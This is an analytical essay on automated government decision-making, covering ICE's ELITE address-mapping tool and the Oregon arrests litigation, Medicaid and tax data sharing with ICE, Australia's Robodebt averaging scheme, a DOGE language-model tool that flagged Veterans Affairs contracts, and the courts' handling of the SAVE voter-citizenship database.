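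The entry also classifies ELITE as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". Under White House rules, an AI use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and such uses need extra risk management. The rules presume that law enforcement uses qualify, but officials can decide that a particular use does not. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counts 46 uses with the same classification as ELITE among DHS's 205 active uses, and 51 that DHS accepts as high-impact. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) finds 35 law enforcement uses in the high-impact group.

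DHS exempts ELITE on the grounds that its outputs are "limited to normalized address data". That may well describe the language model accurately, but it leaves out the map. The exemption makes sense when a judge has already ordered someone's deportation, because the order is the reason for the arrest and the address only tells officers where to go. It makes very little sense when officers are choosing which apartment building to watch, because a cluster of addresses may be their main reason for choosing it.

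Bove reports that neither Palantir nor DHS answered *Fortune*'s questions about how ICE uses ELITE. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has previously justified such work by pointing to serious crime and national security.

### From the map to an arrest in Oregon

In *M-J-M-A- v. Wamsley*, a challenge to ICE's arrests in Oregon, an officer testified that the ELITE app is "kind of like Google Maps" and plots people with an "immigration nexus", according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. That term could mean little more than earlier contact with immigration authorities, so it could apply to people who arrived lawfully and later became citizens. According to testimony, ELITE's leads were also, "generally speaking", "not accurate".

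In October 2025 officers went to an apartment complex in Woodburn, Oregon, after receiving what they called intelligence from ICE's Portland office. They relayed number plates at random to a colleague, who checked them against a database. One officer called the site "target rich" because several of the vehicles belonged to people with a criminal record or a connection to immigration. When a man got into a white van whose owner seemed to be on a target list, they followed it without confirming who was driving. An officer also photographed the woman who became the lead plaintiff and ran her picture through Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app. The app returned a "similar person", and a second search returned somebody else.

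The reported testimony does not establish that ELITE picked out this particular complex, although the court record indicates that ICE used it to find areas where many people with an immigration nexus lived. The testimony does show how uncertainties compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an address is right 90% of the time, that the registered owner of a car at that address is the driver 70% of the time, and that half of the owners on the map are deportable. If these chances are independent, an officer who follows a car has the right person in 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 of cases, or about 32%. The score of 90 on the officer's screen would be accurate, but it would cover only the address. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* raises the related legal problem that a probability attached to an address is neither a warrant nor probable cause, and American law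 requires one or the other for an arrest.

In an opinion issued on 27 February 2026, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai found a pattern of unlawful arrests. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, his injunction bars ICE from making immigration arrests in Oregon without a warrant unless the arresting agent first finds probable cause to believe that the particular person would escape before a warrant could be obtained. ICE must also report on its warrantless arrests every 30 days. The government appealed in April. Officers can still use the map to decide where to wait, because the injunction regulates only the arrests.

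### Health and tax records in the courts

A second group of cases concerns the data used in such tools. Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Immigrants without legal status cannot enrol in ordinary Medicaid, but it pays for their emergency treatment, and some states cover more of their care with their own money.

The Independent's *After judge's ruling, HHS authorized to resume sharing some Medicaid data* reports that in June 2025 the health department gave deportation officials data on millions of Medicaid enrollees in a handful of states. A month later, a new agreement gave DHS daily access to the personal data of all 77 million enrollees, including home addresses and Social Security numbers. The departments announced neither step. Twenty-two states sued, and Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the sharing in August. EFF also asked a federal judge to stop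 the government from using Medicaid data for deportations.

At the end of December, Chhabria allowed some of the data sharing to resume. He held that the law clearly authorises the health department to share basic details, such as addresses and phone numbers, of people living in the country illegally. While the case continues, he barred the department from sharing sensitive medical information, or any of the 22 states' data on citizens and lawful immigrants. He called the government's broader policies "totally unclear". Vollers (2026), in *ICE Is Using Medicaid Data to Find Out Where Immigrants Live*, notes that the ruling gives no protection in the 28 states that did not sue.

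This compromise depends on separating one group of patients from the rest. KFF, a health policy research organisation that Bove cites, warned that if the government's files resemble those that researchers use, nobody can isolate the people who lack legal status. The separation did fail in some way. *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that in July 2026 new court filings revealed that Medicaid officials had improperly given ICE data about millions of people, and that ICE had passed the data on to Palantir. A court can order officials to delete such records, but it has to rely on them and the company to find every copy. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that the judge is also unsure how the injunction applies to people who came to the country as children and have temporary protection from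 deportation, so he has told both sides to agree on its scope.

Tax records have stronger legal protection because Congress made them confidential by law, except in listed cases. In August 2025 the Internal Revenue Service gave ICE addresses for about 47,000 of the 1.28 million people ICE had asked about. A federal judge in Washington suspended the arrangement that November, finding it probably unlawful, but in February 2026 an appeals court declined to block the sharing in a separate suit. Courts have intervened in both disputes but have not settled how much data ICE may obtain from other agencies.

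### Why the same mechanism has different results

The largest difference between Xinjiang and the United States is what people can do after being wrongly flagged. People in the Xinjiang camps had no right to a lawyer and no effective way to complain of mistreatment, according to Human Rights Watch. The lead plaintiff in Oregon went to court on the day of her arrest, and ICE released her within days. Many of Xinjiang's surveillance practices appear to violate Chinese law, but the ministry that runs the police answers only to the Communist Party, so the law did not protect people in practice.

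Outsiders can also find out far more about ICE than about the Xinjiang platform. *404 Media* and the Freedom of the Press Foundation obtained the Medicaid agreement by suing DHS, officers have had to testify under oath, and critics can dispute specifics in even the sparse inventory entry for ELITE. For the Xinjiang platform, outsiders have to rely on a copied app, leaked papers and the accounts of people who got out.

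The penalties also differ. Officials in Xinjiang interned people indefinitely for conduct that was not a crime, such as using certain messaging apps. ICE's targets face detention and possible deportation under immigration law, and deportation can separate a family permanently. However, a citizen or lawful resident whom officers arrest by mistake has a legal claim to release.

The two systems still have much in common. In both places, officials searched records that other agencies had collected from people who were not under suspicion at the time. A weak connection, such as a cousin's new phone number or a naturalised citizen's old visa file, could be enough to attract attention. Officers in both systems were also under pressure to produce numbers. In Xinjiang the app scored officials, and in Oregon an ICE agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. The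 American safeguards mostly work after the event. The courts limited ICE's access to Medicaid data only after the health department had handed over millions of records, and Judge Kasubhai's injunction came months after the arrests in Woodburn.

### Officers who defer to a score

Both governments can point out that a human officer makes the final decision. Just Security, a law and policy journal, objected to the same defence in an earlier DHS inventory, because people's tendency to defer to automated outputs is well documented. This could plausibly happen at ICE's tip line. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* describes a language model that summarises each tip so that an analyst gets the gist before reading the details. An analyst in a hurry may read only the summary and miss whatever the model left out.

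The Oregon testimony suggests that officers defer to software because of their incentives, whereas the usual explanation is that people trust computers too much. An ICE officer knew that ELITE's leads were generally inaccurate, and the agency used them anyway. Officers had little to lose by following a bad lead, but their team could fall short of its eight arrests if they ignored a good one. The incentive was far stronger in Xinjiang, where an official who cleared the wrong person might end up in a camp, so training officers to be more sceptical of software would do little in either case.

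How often reviewers reject the system's results is a better test of human review. In southern Xinjiang, the bulletin's figures imply a rejection rate of at most 1.7%, even if officials cleared every person the bulletin doesn't account for. DHS's entry for ELITE gives no rejection rate, so readers can't use the inventory to assess DHS's claim that officers validate the leads. A high rate would not prove that reviewers reject the right leads, but a rate near zero over thousands of cases would be strong evidence that the review is nominal when the tool's own users call it inaccurate.

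Judge Kasubhai's order requires the agent to make a finding about escape risk, which no address score or map can supply, and to document the facts behind the arrest. An agent can still write a stock justification without thinking, but the 30-day reports give the plaintiffs' lawyers a chance to notice if every arrest has the same one.

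## Australia's Robodebt and the scale of automated error

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. The officials who designed it wanted people to make as few of the decisions as possible. Their software compared tax records with benefit records, calculated debts and sent demands for repayment. These were automated decisions, which a system makes about a person with no human review or only nominal review.

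The software was not AI in any modern sense. The royal commission into the scheme, an official inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. It described "a system of business rules" that could take only fixed actions on the data it received, in a passage that appears in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), calls the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

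### How averaging produces a debt

Australian benefits fall as a person's wages rise, and the law counts what the person earned in each fortnight. Recipients reported their wages every fortnight to the Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink. The tax office had annual totals from employers, who did not have to say which part of the year a person had worked.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes how Robodebt joined the two sets of records. The software took a person's wages for the year and spread them evenly over its 26 fortnights. It worked out how far this averaged wage exceeded the wage the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits, then invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported. If they failed to, it demanded repayment. (Where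 an employer had given dates, the software often averaged over that period instead.)

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other 13. She truthfully reports no wages while on benefits. Her wages for the year total A$26,000, so averaging assigns her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. To calculate the debt, suppose also that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. These rates are invented, but real benefits work in a similar way.

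| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual wage | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged wage | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on the averaged wage | None claimed | A$100 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the supposed overpayment comes to A$5,850. The scheme's 10% penalty would raise it to A$6,435, although she received exactly what the law allowed. Averaging also understates her wages for the months she worked, but this does not reduce the debt, because she claimed no benefit then.

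Deanna Amato brought a test case against the scheme in 2019. She had worked full time for six months, then stopped to study and claimed a student payment, but the software spread her wages over the whole year.

Averaging works for people whose wages never change, but few people on benefits have steady wages. The researcher who analysed the government's data for the royal commission reported in The Conversation that, among recipients who had any earnings, the share with a stable income over the year was under 3% for youth payments, around 5% for unemployment and student payments, and between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. Most of the others had large swings in income. Some of them had under-reported their wages and did owe money, but nobody could tell from an annual average who they were or how much they owed.

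### Fifty times as many cases

For years before Robodebt, Human Services compared its records with the tax office's and treated a mismatch as the start of an inquiry. Each year compliance officers read the 20,000 or so files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, contacted the recipients and, if that did not settle the matter, required employers to supply detailed pay records. In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, roughly fifty times the rate of the manual reviews. By late January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

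The officers had chosen cases where an overpayment was likely and then investigated them, and the department lost both functions. The new scheme aimed to process 866,857 discrepancies from just three financial years, including many weak ones. As with Sacramento's electricity threshold, selecting cases less strictly lowers precision. The royal commission thought the old reviews had probably already found most of the money.

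Caseworkers make mistakes too, but they make different ones, and a second caseworker will often catch what the first missed. Robodebt's mistakes were correlated. If the rule was wrong about one person who had worked for half the year, it was wrong about nearly everyone else who had done so, and running the calculation again would only repeat the error.

In principle this makes an automated error easier to correct, since fixing it once helps everyone. But somebody has to treat the first successful complaint as evidence that the rule is wrong, and Human Services did not. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, repeatedly set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove them. The department complied with each ruling in that person's case and otherwise ignored it. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made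 them easier to ignore.

### Treating silence as proof

Under the old procedure, an officer had to establish that a debt existed. Robodebt reversed the burden of proof. People who never answered the department's letter, or whose explanation it rejected, got a debt based on averaged income. Many others logged on and confirmed a correct income total for the year, then got a debt as well because nobody had warned them how the department would use their answer.

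The department had reason to expect this, because only about 40% of people made contact in its 2015 pilots. According to a passage in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, those results implied that 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. Letters went to old addresses, or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters to push people onto the website. The demands reached back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had closed.

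Silence is evidence of a debt only if people who owe money are more likely to stay silent than people who don't. If 60% of both groups never reply because the letter went to the wrong house, their silence is no evidence of who owes money. Yet out of 1,000 people with false debts, 600 would still be charged because they never replied. Some of the other 400 would be charged too, because they confirmed the annual figure or couldn't find a payslip. Voters wrongly flagged by a citizenship check can lose their registration in the same way if officials remove everyone who does not answer a letter.

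Reversing the burden also hid the errors from managers, who measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. An undisputed false debt counted towards both. A Centrelink whistleblower said staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied. The minister's office said such claims were incorrect, but the department then introduced a manual check.

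In 2017 a government lawyer defended averaging as a last resort when somebody gave no information. People usually know their own earnings better than an agency does, and the agency needs some way to act when they refuse to cooperate. But the department could require employers to hand over pay records and had dropped that step to save money, so averaging was hardly a last resort. The lawyer also cited no statute or case that allowed an estimate to replace a person's actual earnings.

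### Legal warnings, harm and repayment

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, warned that averaging might conflict with the law. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By early March the proposal for cabinet said that no new legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme in 2017, Social Services officials wrongly told him that the process had changed since the lawyers' warning. He reported that the system's rules followed the law, and ministers cited his report against their critics.

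An outside law firm advised in August 2018 that averaging was not permissible, but Social Services left the advice in draft and did not act on it. The Solicitor-General, the government's second-highest law officer, reached much the same view in September 2019, and the government stopped relying on averages alone that November. When Amato's case settled, the Federal Court declared that averaged tax data could not establish a debt.

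The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues preparing the cabinet submission and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people. It referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

Some people first learned of their debts from debt collectors. The department could also withhold part of a person's current benefits or take their tax refund, mostly through notices that its systems generated automatically. Some people died by suicide after receiving debts, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that some of their mothers gave evidence. The royal commission found that those deaths may have led to internal reviews of the individual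 cases, but not to a review of the scheme.

The 2015 budget forecast savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from the package of measures that included Robodebt. Instead, the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. A class action produced about A$112 million more in 2022. After the royal commission uncovered new evidence, the claimants appealed, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Chronicle.lu puts the total of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved the latest deal in June 2026, fixed payments should arrive by March 2027, and people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, 13 years after the first pilots.

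### A language model reads the veterans' contracts

In 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used a language model to look for contracts it could cancel. The tool assessed contracts rather than people, so the comparison with Robodebt is imperfect. But unlike Robodebt, it could read ordinary text and apply a loosely worded instruction.

ProPublica (2025), an investigative newsroom, obtained the tool's code and the list of contracts the tool had flagged. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, wrote the first version on his second day at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk then ran. The tool labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning the VA could cancel them.

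The tool read only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct figures were in a public database. Lavingia had instructed it to spare contracts for "direct patient care", so it flagged internet connections for VA offices as too remote from patients.

One contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model marked every field "not found" but still recommended cancellation, on the grounds that it had found no evidence of essential medical work. It repeated Robodebt's error by counting a missing record against the contract. ProPublica also found that whenever Lavingia clarified the instructions in response to earlier mistakes, he was correcting the model for flagging too few contracts. He thought a DOGE colleague had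 probably complained that the model was not aggressive enough.

Lavingia says people reviewed every contract before any cancellation and VA staff corrected the wrong values. The VA describes several rounds of review by its experts. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device for cancer research, but this does not prove that the flags were the reason. Outsiders cannot tell how often the reviewers overruled the tool. The VA spoke of nearly 600 cancellations, while Democratic lawmakers counted 655 and, ProPublica reported, called the agency's lists incomplete and inaccurate. Before Lavingia arrived, VA staff sometimes had only a few hours and 255 characters to defend a contract, and if those limits stayed in place after he arrived, their review cannot have caught much.

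### Faults that a better model would fix, and faults it would not

The tool's reading errors came from an old model and hasty engineering. OpenAI's models at the time could accept more than fifty times as much text, but Lavingia had to use an older one that the VA had already paid for. A current model given the whole document would probably have found the sentence calling ceiling lifts critical safety devices. Robodebt made some errors of this sort too. It sometimes counted wages twice because an employer's name appeared differently in two sets of records, and language models are good at matching names. They could also find a person's report that she had lost her job in her file.

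No model can recover information that is missing from its data. Wages of A$26,000 a year could mean 13 fortnights at A$2,000, 26 at A$1,000 or many other patterns. A good model would flag this and request payslips, but a department that wants savings can set it to calculate the debt anyway, as the old software did.

A capable AI assistant would probably have warned officials that averaging was unlawful. But their own lawyers had already warned them, and the cabinet proposal left the warning out.

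Better AI could do more to improve notice and appeals. It could search for a current address, explain a calculation in plain language and answer every phone call, which would have helped people a great deal. But the agency chose to leave out the phone number, and better software would not prevent an agency from making that choice again. A fluent letter might even discourage people from disputing a false debt by making it look as though someone had checked their case.

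### The case for automating anyway

Slow decisions by human caseworkers also harm people. According to an internal email obtained by ProPublica, the US Department of Veterans Affairs receives more than 2 million disability claims a year and takes an average of 130 days to decide one. A small pilot had processed 3% of recent claims in under 30 days, and officials hoped to raise that share to 30% and then higher. Software also treats identical cases the same way, whereas the result of a manual review can depend on which officer handles it. iTnews' *OAIC calls on federal agencies to be transparent on ADM use* cites efficiency and consistency as the main benefits of automated decisions.

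A fair comparison would also need the caseworkers' error rate, which the royal commission's overview does not give. Caseworkers also used averaging in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. If caseworkers got 10% of their 20,000 reviews wrong each year, they would make 2,000 mistakes. A system sending 20,000 letters a week would have to be wrong in fewer than 0.2% of cases to make no more mistakes than that in a year. Software can therefore be much more accurate than people and still make more mistakes in total.

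This arithmetic is a stronger argument against automated debt collection than against automated payment. A system that approves fifty times as many valid disability claims does fifty times as much good, and its mistakes mostly cost the government money it can afford to lose. A sensible division would let software approve clear claims quickly and require a person to establish the facts before the government refuses a claim or demands money back.

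### Australian law since the royal commission

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain explanations on departments' websites, and published rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems, and a return to the six-year limit on recovering welfare debts, so that people would not have to find very old payslips.

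The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has implemented the recommendations on how departments write budget proposals and respond to the Ombudsman. The legal framework for automated decisions has been slower to develop. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* records more than 40 submissions to a public consultation, and in 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead the framework's development. Australia's information commissioner found that only 4 of the 23 agencies it reviewed disclosed their use of automated decisions, and those four did not make clear how they used them.

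Agencies are automating decisions before the framework is in place. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a tool that has set the level of funding for aged care since November 2025. People collect the information but cannot override the result, even though many people whose health had worsened received less support. European law gives people a right to human review of some automated decisions. In Australia, a coalition of senators has won Senate approval for a private member's bill that would let assessors overrule the tool, but the lower house has not passed it. A separate bill would allow computers to exercise discretion in the national disability insurance scheme. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reports that some severe automated penalties for welfare recipients were due to resume in late October, more than two years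 after officials began suspending them because of an error-ridden IT system.

In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would ban unlawful automation and most automation of discretionary judgements, and would require risk assessments and explanations, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). According to an article on Kate Chaney's website (2026), the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards.

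A ban on unlawful automation would have added little in 2015, when officials already had legal advice against averaging. Publishing the rules would have helped more, since anyone who knew that the software divided annual wages by 26 could have seen the problem. Even that might not have been enough, because the scheme ran for almost three more years after the main federation of welfare charities explained the error to the minister in December 2016 and newspapers reported many examples within weeks. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped to prompt the 2018 legal advice, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. The royal commission's proposed auditor could monitor and audit systems, but the recommendation does not mention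 a power to suspend a system while somebody checks whether it is lawful.

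## The SAVE database and the pooling of federal records

American courts can order an agency to stop using an unlawful system, a power that Australia's royal commission did not propose for its auditor. In June 2026 a federal judge used this power against the SAVE database (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), but three months later the Supreme Court suspended her order. DHS, ICE's parent department, runs SAVE so that other agencies can check people's citizenship or immigration status.

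SAVE is an automated system that matches records using fixed rules, not a model that learned from data. It is a test case for access rules, which are legal or technical limits on which data a system may reach and for what purpose. The rule here is the Privacy Act of 1974, which contains a version of purpose limitation, the principle that an agency may not use data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for.

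### What the 2025 overhaul changed

SAVE began as a way to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. Officials looked up one person at a time and had to enter a DHS-issued number, such as an alien registration number. Most people born in the United States have no such number, so SAVE generally couldn't search for them. It was also a poor tool for checking voter rolls, because election offices seldom know anyone's immigration number.

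In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS and the Social Security Administration (SSA), which issues Social Security numbers and pays pensions and disability benefits, to help states verify voters' citizenship. The two agencies signed an agreement on 15 May and launched a new version of SAVE a week later. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against it in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), and her opinion is the main account of how it works. She identifies three changes: SAVE now includes citizens by birth, it can search the SSA's master file by full or partial Social Security number, and officials can upload a spreadsheet of many people at once.

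These changes turned a tool for looking up individual immigrants into one that can check nearly everyone with a Social Security number in bulk. They also have a sensible rationale, since only citizens may vote in federal elections and states are responsible for keeping their voter rolls accurate. Citizens whose status SAVE confirms don't have to do anything.

### One voter's record

Suppose a woman comes to Texas as a student, gets a Social Security number to work on campus, becomes an American citizen ten years later and then registers to vote. A state official enters her name, her date of birth and the last four digits of her Social Security number in a spreadsheet with thousands of other rows, then uploads it, giving voter verification as the reason.

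SAVE passes her details to the SSA, which searches its master file and tells DHS whether her name, birth date and number match, whether she was born abroad and whether she has died. The SSA also sends her full Social Security number, although the state supplied only four digits, and a one-letter citizenship code. "A" stands for a US citizen, "B" for a legal immigrant who may work, and "E" for a foreign student with restricted permission to work. Her code is still "E", which was correct when she applied for the number.

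If SAVE has her alien registration number, either from the state or from the SSA's file, it also searches immigration databases, which should show that she became a citizen. Otherwise, the search ends and Texas receives a request for the number, which it probably does not have.

| Reply to the state | When SAVE sends it |
|---|---|
| US citizen | The SSA's record lists the voter as a citizen |
| Deceased | The SSA's record lists the voter as dead |
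| Immigration number required | The SSA's record suggests a non-citizen, and SAVE has no immigration number to search with |
| No record returned, or full Social Security number required | The match with the SSA's record is inconclusive |
| US citizen, lawful permanent resident or another status, or a request for documents | SAVE has also searched immigration records |

Under DHS's standard agreement, a state must ask a voter for proof of citizenship if SAVE returns any result other than "US citizen". A voter whose records are incomplete therefore faces the same demand as one whose records show she is not a citizen. Texas gives people 30 days to send proof before it cancels their registration.

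This mistake is predictable because new citizens have no duty to tell the SSA about their change of status until they ask for a replacement card or claim a benefit. The agency describes its citizenship data as accurate for its own programmes but possibly out of date for other uses. Robodebt misused annual tax data in much the same way. In both cases, purpose limitation, which is usually defended as a protection for privacy, would also have prevented errors.

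DHS warned in internal privacy reviews from July and September 2025 that inaccuracies in the SSA's data "could cause incomplete or false results". It also recorded in these reviews that the new SAVE was "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act, but kept it running.

Four naturalised citizens in Texas described the consequences in sworn statements. Two kept their registrations by sending proof of citizenship. Texas cancelled the other two registrations, one without the voter's knowledge, and had restored neither when those two voters filed their statements. Texas had also announced that it would ask its attorney general to investigate anyone who had voted and whom it deemed a non-citizen.

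### How often SAVE is wrong

Nobody has published a national error rate for SAVE. The best local figure comes from Travis County, Texas, where an investigation found that 25% of the people SAVE had flagged as non-citizens had already proved their citizenship. Texas did not dispute this. At most 75% of the people flagged there were therefore non-citizens, and fewer if any of the others were citizens who had never had to show proof.

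Because very few registered voters are non-citizens, even a low error rate can mean that most of the people SAVE flags are citizens. In a hypothetical state with 10 million registered voters, suppose 2,000 are non-citizens. If SAVE flagged all 2,000 but also failed to recognise 1 in every 2,000 citizens, it would wrongly flag about 5,000 people. Nearly all of them would be naturalised citizens, so a system that is right about 99.95% of citizens overall could still have a much higher error rate for naturalised citizens.

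The government and Texas replied that only a tiny share of voters have outdated records, and that Texas never cancels a registration based on a SAVE result alone. The second point is true but not very reassuring, because the extra check is a request for documents from the voter. Texas cancels the registration if the voter does not reply in time, much as Robodebt counted a failure to reply against people.

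### The data centre that Congress rejected

The Privacy Act of 1974 grew out of proposals in the 1960s for a federal data centre, which would have combined the records of many agencies and probably identified people by their Social Security numbers. The proposals caused a public outcry, and critical hearings in Congress effectively ended the plan. The Act was meant to stop the executive branch from building such a centre later, whether openly or by gradually linking the files it already had.

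The Act forbids a federal agency to disclose a person's record to anyone, including another agency, without that person's written consent, unless an exception applies. The important exception for data pooling is the "routine use", which the Act defines as using a record for a purpose "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected". Sending a pensioner's address to the Treasury so it can post a cheque would easily qualify. Courts look for a "meaningful degree of convergence" between the agency's reason for collecting the record and its reason for sharing it, so a disclosure does not qualify just because the agency makes it often.

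An agency that creates or changes a system of records must also publish a notice explaining whose records it holds, where they come from, who may use them and how people can challenge mistakes. It must notify Congress and give the public at least 30 days to comment before a new use begins.

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 requires an agency to sign a written agreement with the recipient before it discloses records for a computer matching programme. The recipient may not copy the records or pass them on unless the law or the match requires it.

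The 1988 law also provides that nothing in it authorises an agency to merge other agencies' records into a national data bank or to link their computer systems directly. This clause does not prohibit either practice, so an agency can still look for permission in another statute. Sooknanan did not need to decide the claims about matching agreements, because she found enough violations elsewhere.

### The ruling of June 2026

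The League of Women Voters, a civic group that registers voters, sued in September 2025 with several of its local branches and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. That November, Judge Sooknanan refused to suspend SAVE while the case continued, because the plaintiffs had not shown that it would cause irreparable harm. States then ran their voter rolls through the system, and some of the League's members lost their registrations. On 22 June 2026, she vacated the new version of SAVE, which meant restoring the old one.

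One ground was the Social Security Act, which forbids officials to disclose Social Security numbers and related records that they hold under laws passed since October 1990. The government and Texas argued that the plaintiffs could not enforce this provision and that other laws overrode it. They never argued that SAVE complied with it, so Sooknanan treated the violation as conceded. That was enough for the plaintiffs to win, but she did not examine how much the 1990 date narrows the rule.

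On the Privacy Act, Sooknanan reasoned that the SSA collected citizenship data to decide who could work and who could receive benefits, and that checking voters has no real connection with either. The government answered that the SSA issues Social Security numbers and so never "collected" them. Sooknanan replied that the agency creates a record when it attaches a number to the name and other details on someone's application. The government also pointed out that agencies already use the numbers widely to identify people, but if common practice made a use compatible with the purpose of collection, each breach of the rule would help justify the next.

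The public notices came too late for people to comment before DHS put the new SAVE into use. DHS launched the system on 22 May 2025 but did not publish its notice until 31 October, after a hearing in the lawsuit. The notice made the new system effective immediately and invited comments until 1 December, when the new routine uses would begin regardless of the comments received.

### The immigration law of 1996

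The government's best argument comes from the Illegal Immigration Reform and Immigrant Responsibility Act of 1996, which Congress passed 22 years after the Privacy Act. The 1996 law provides that immigration authorities "shall respond" when a federal, state or local agency asks about the citizenship or immigration status of "any individual" for a lawful purpose. A companion provision bars officials from restricting the exchange of such information with the immigration authorities, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law.

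The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this defence of SAVE for several reasons. American judges presume that Congress does not implicitly repeal one law when it passes another, so they try to give effect to both. DHS and its predecessor had answered inquiries for almost three decades without the SSA's data, which suggests that agencies can obey both laws. The companion provision bars officials from obstructing sharing but does not authorise sharing that another federal law forbids, as the Justice Department's own lawyers concluded in 1999 about census records. Finally, the 1996 law set up a temporary programme that let employers check Social Security numbers, and it strictly limited what the SSA could reveal through it. Those limits would make little sense if another section of the same law let the agency share everything.

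The last argument is the strongest. The argument from past practice is weaker than it looks, because the old SAVE could usually check only people who had dealt with the immigration authorities. If a state asked whether a voter born in Ohio was a citizen, the system generally had no records to search. A duty to answer questions about "any individual" is hard to fulfil without records on people born in the country. But that duty does not obviously include a power to take whatever records would improve the answer, and Congress did not say in 1996 that a state could ask about its whole electorate at once.

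### The stay of September 2026

In *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused the government's request on 4 September to suspend Sooknanan's ruling. The vote was two to one, according to Democracy Docket's *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid to revive DHS*. The government then went to the Supreme Court, which suspended the ruling on 25 September by six votes to three.

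CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database to check voter citizenship for now* reports that the majority, in an unsigned opinion, found that immigration law gives the federal government "an obligation to respond" to election officials who want to verify voters' citizenship. Sooknanan's order stopped the government from using "the program it believes is best suited to the task". The majority thought that the plaintiffs' claims "likely lack merit" and that it would probably reverse her. It also objected that her order blocked even inquiries about individual voters and hampered the government's help to states before the midterm elections.

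This reasoning has support beyond deference to the president. When Congress imposes a duty without specifying the method, courts normally let the agency choose one, and a judge who bars the agency from using its best tool makes the duty harder to perform. An election also has a fixed date, so the government could not recover the lost time by winning the case later. The Solicitor General added that SAVE itself disqualifies nobody, so voters who lose their registrations should blame the states.

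Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, disagreed. She wrote that burdening or disenfranchising "even a few lawful voters" outweighed any harm to the government, which loses nothing when a court blocks an action it probably has no authority to take. Federal law already barred states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of an election, and the coming election was 39 days away. Jackson pointed out that states could still use the new SAVE to check voters individually.

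The 90-day rule weakens both sides' claims of urgency. States could not lawfully have used SAVE for a mass removal before the vote, so the stay put fewer voters at immediate risk, but the government also had less need for it. Each side's view of the harm mostly follows from its view of the law, since blocking SAVE injures the government only if SAVE is lawful. The stay therefore depended almost entirely on the Court's prediction of who would eventually win, which it made 17 days after the government applied.

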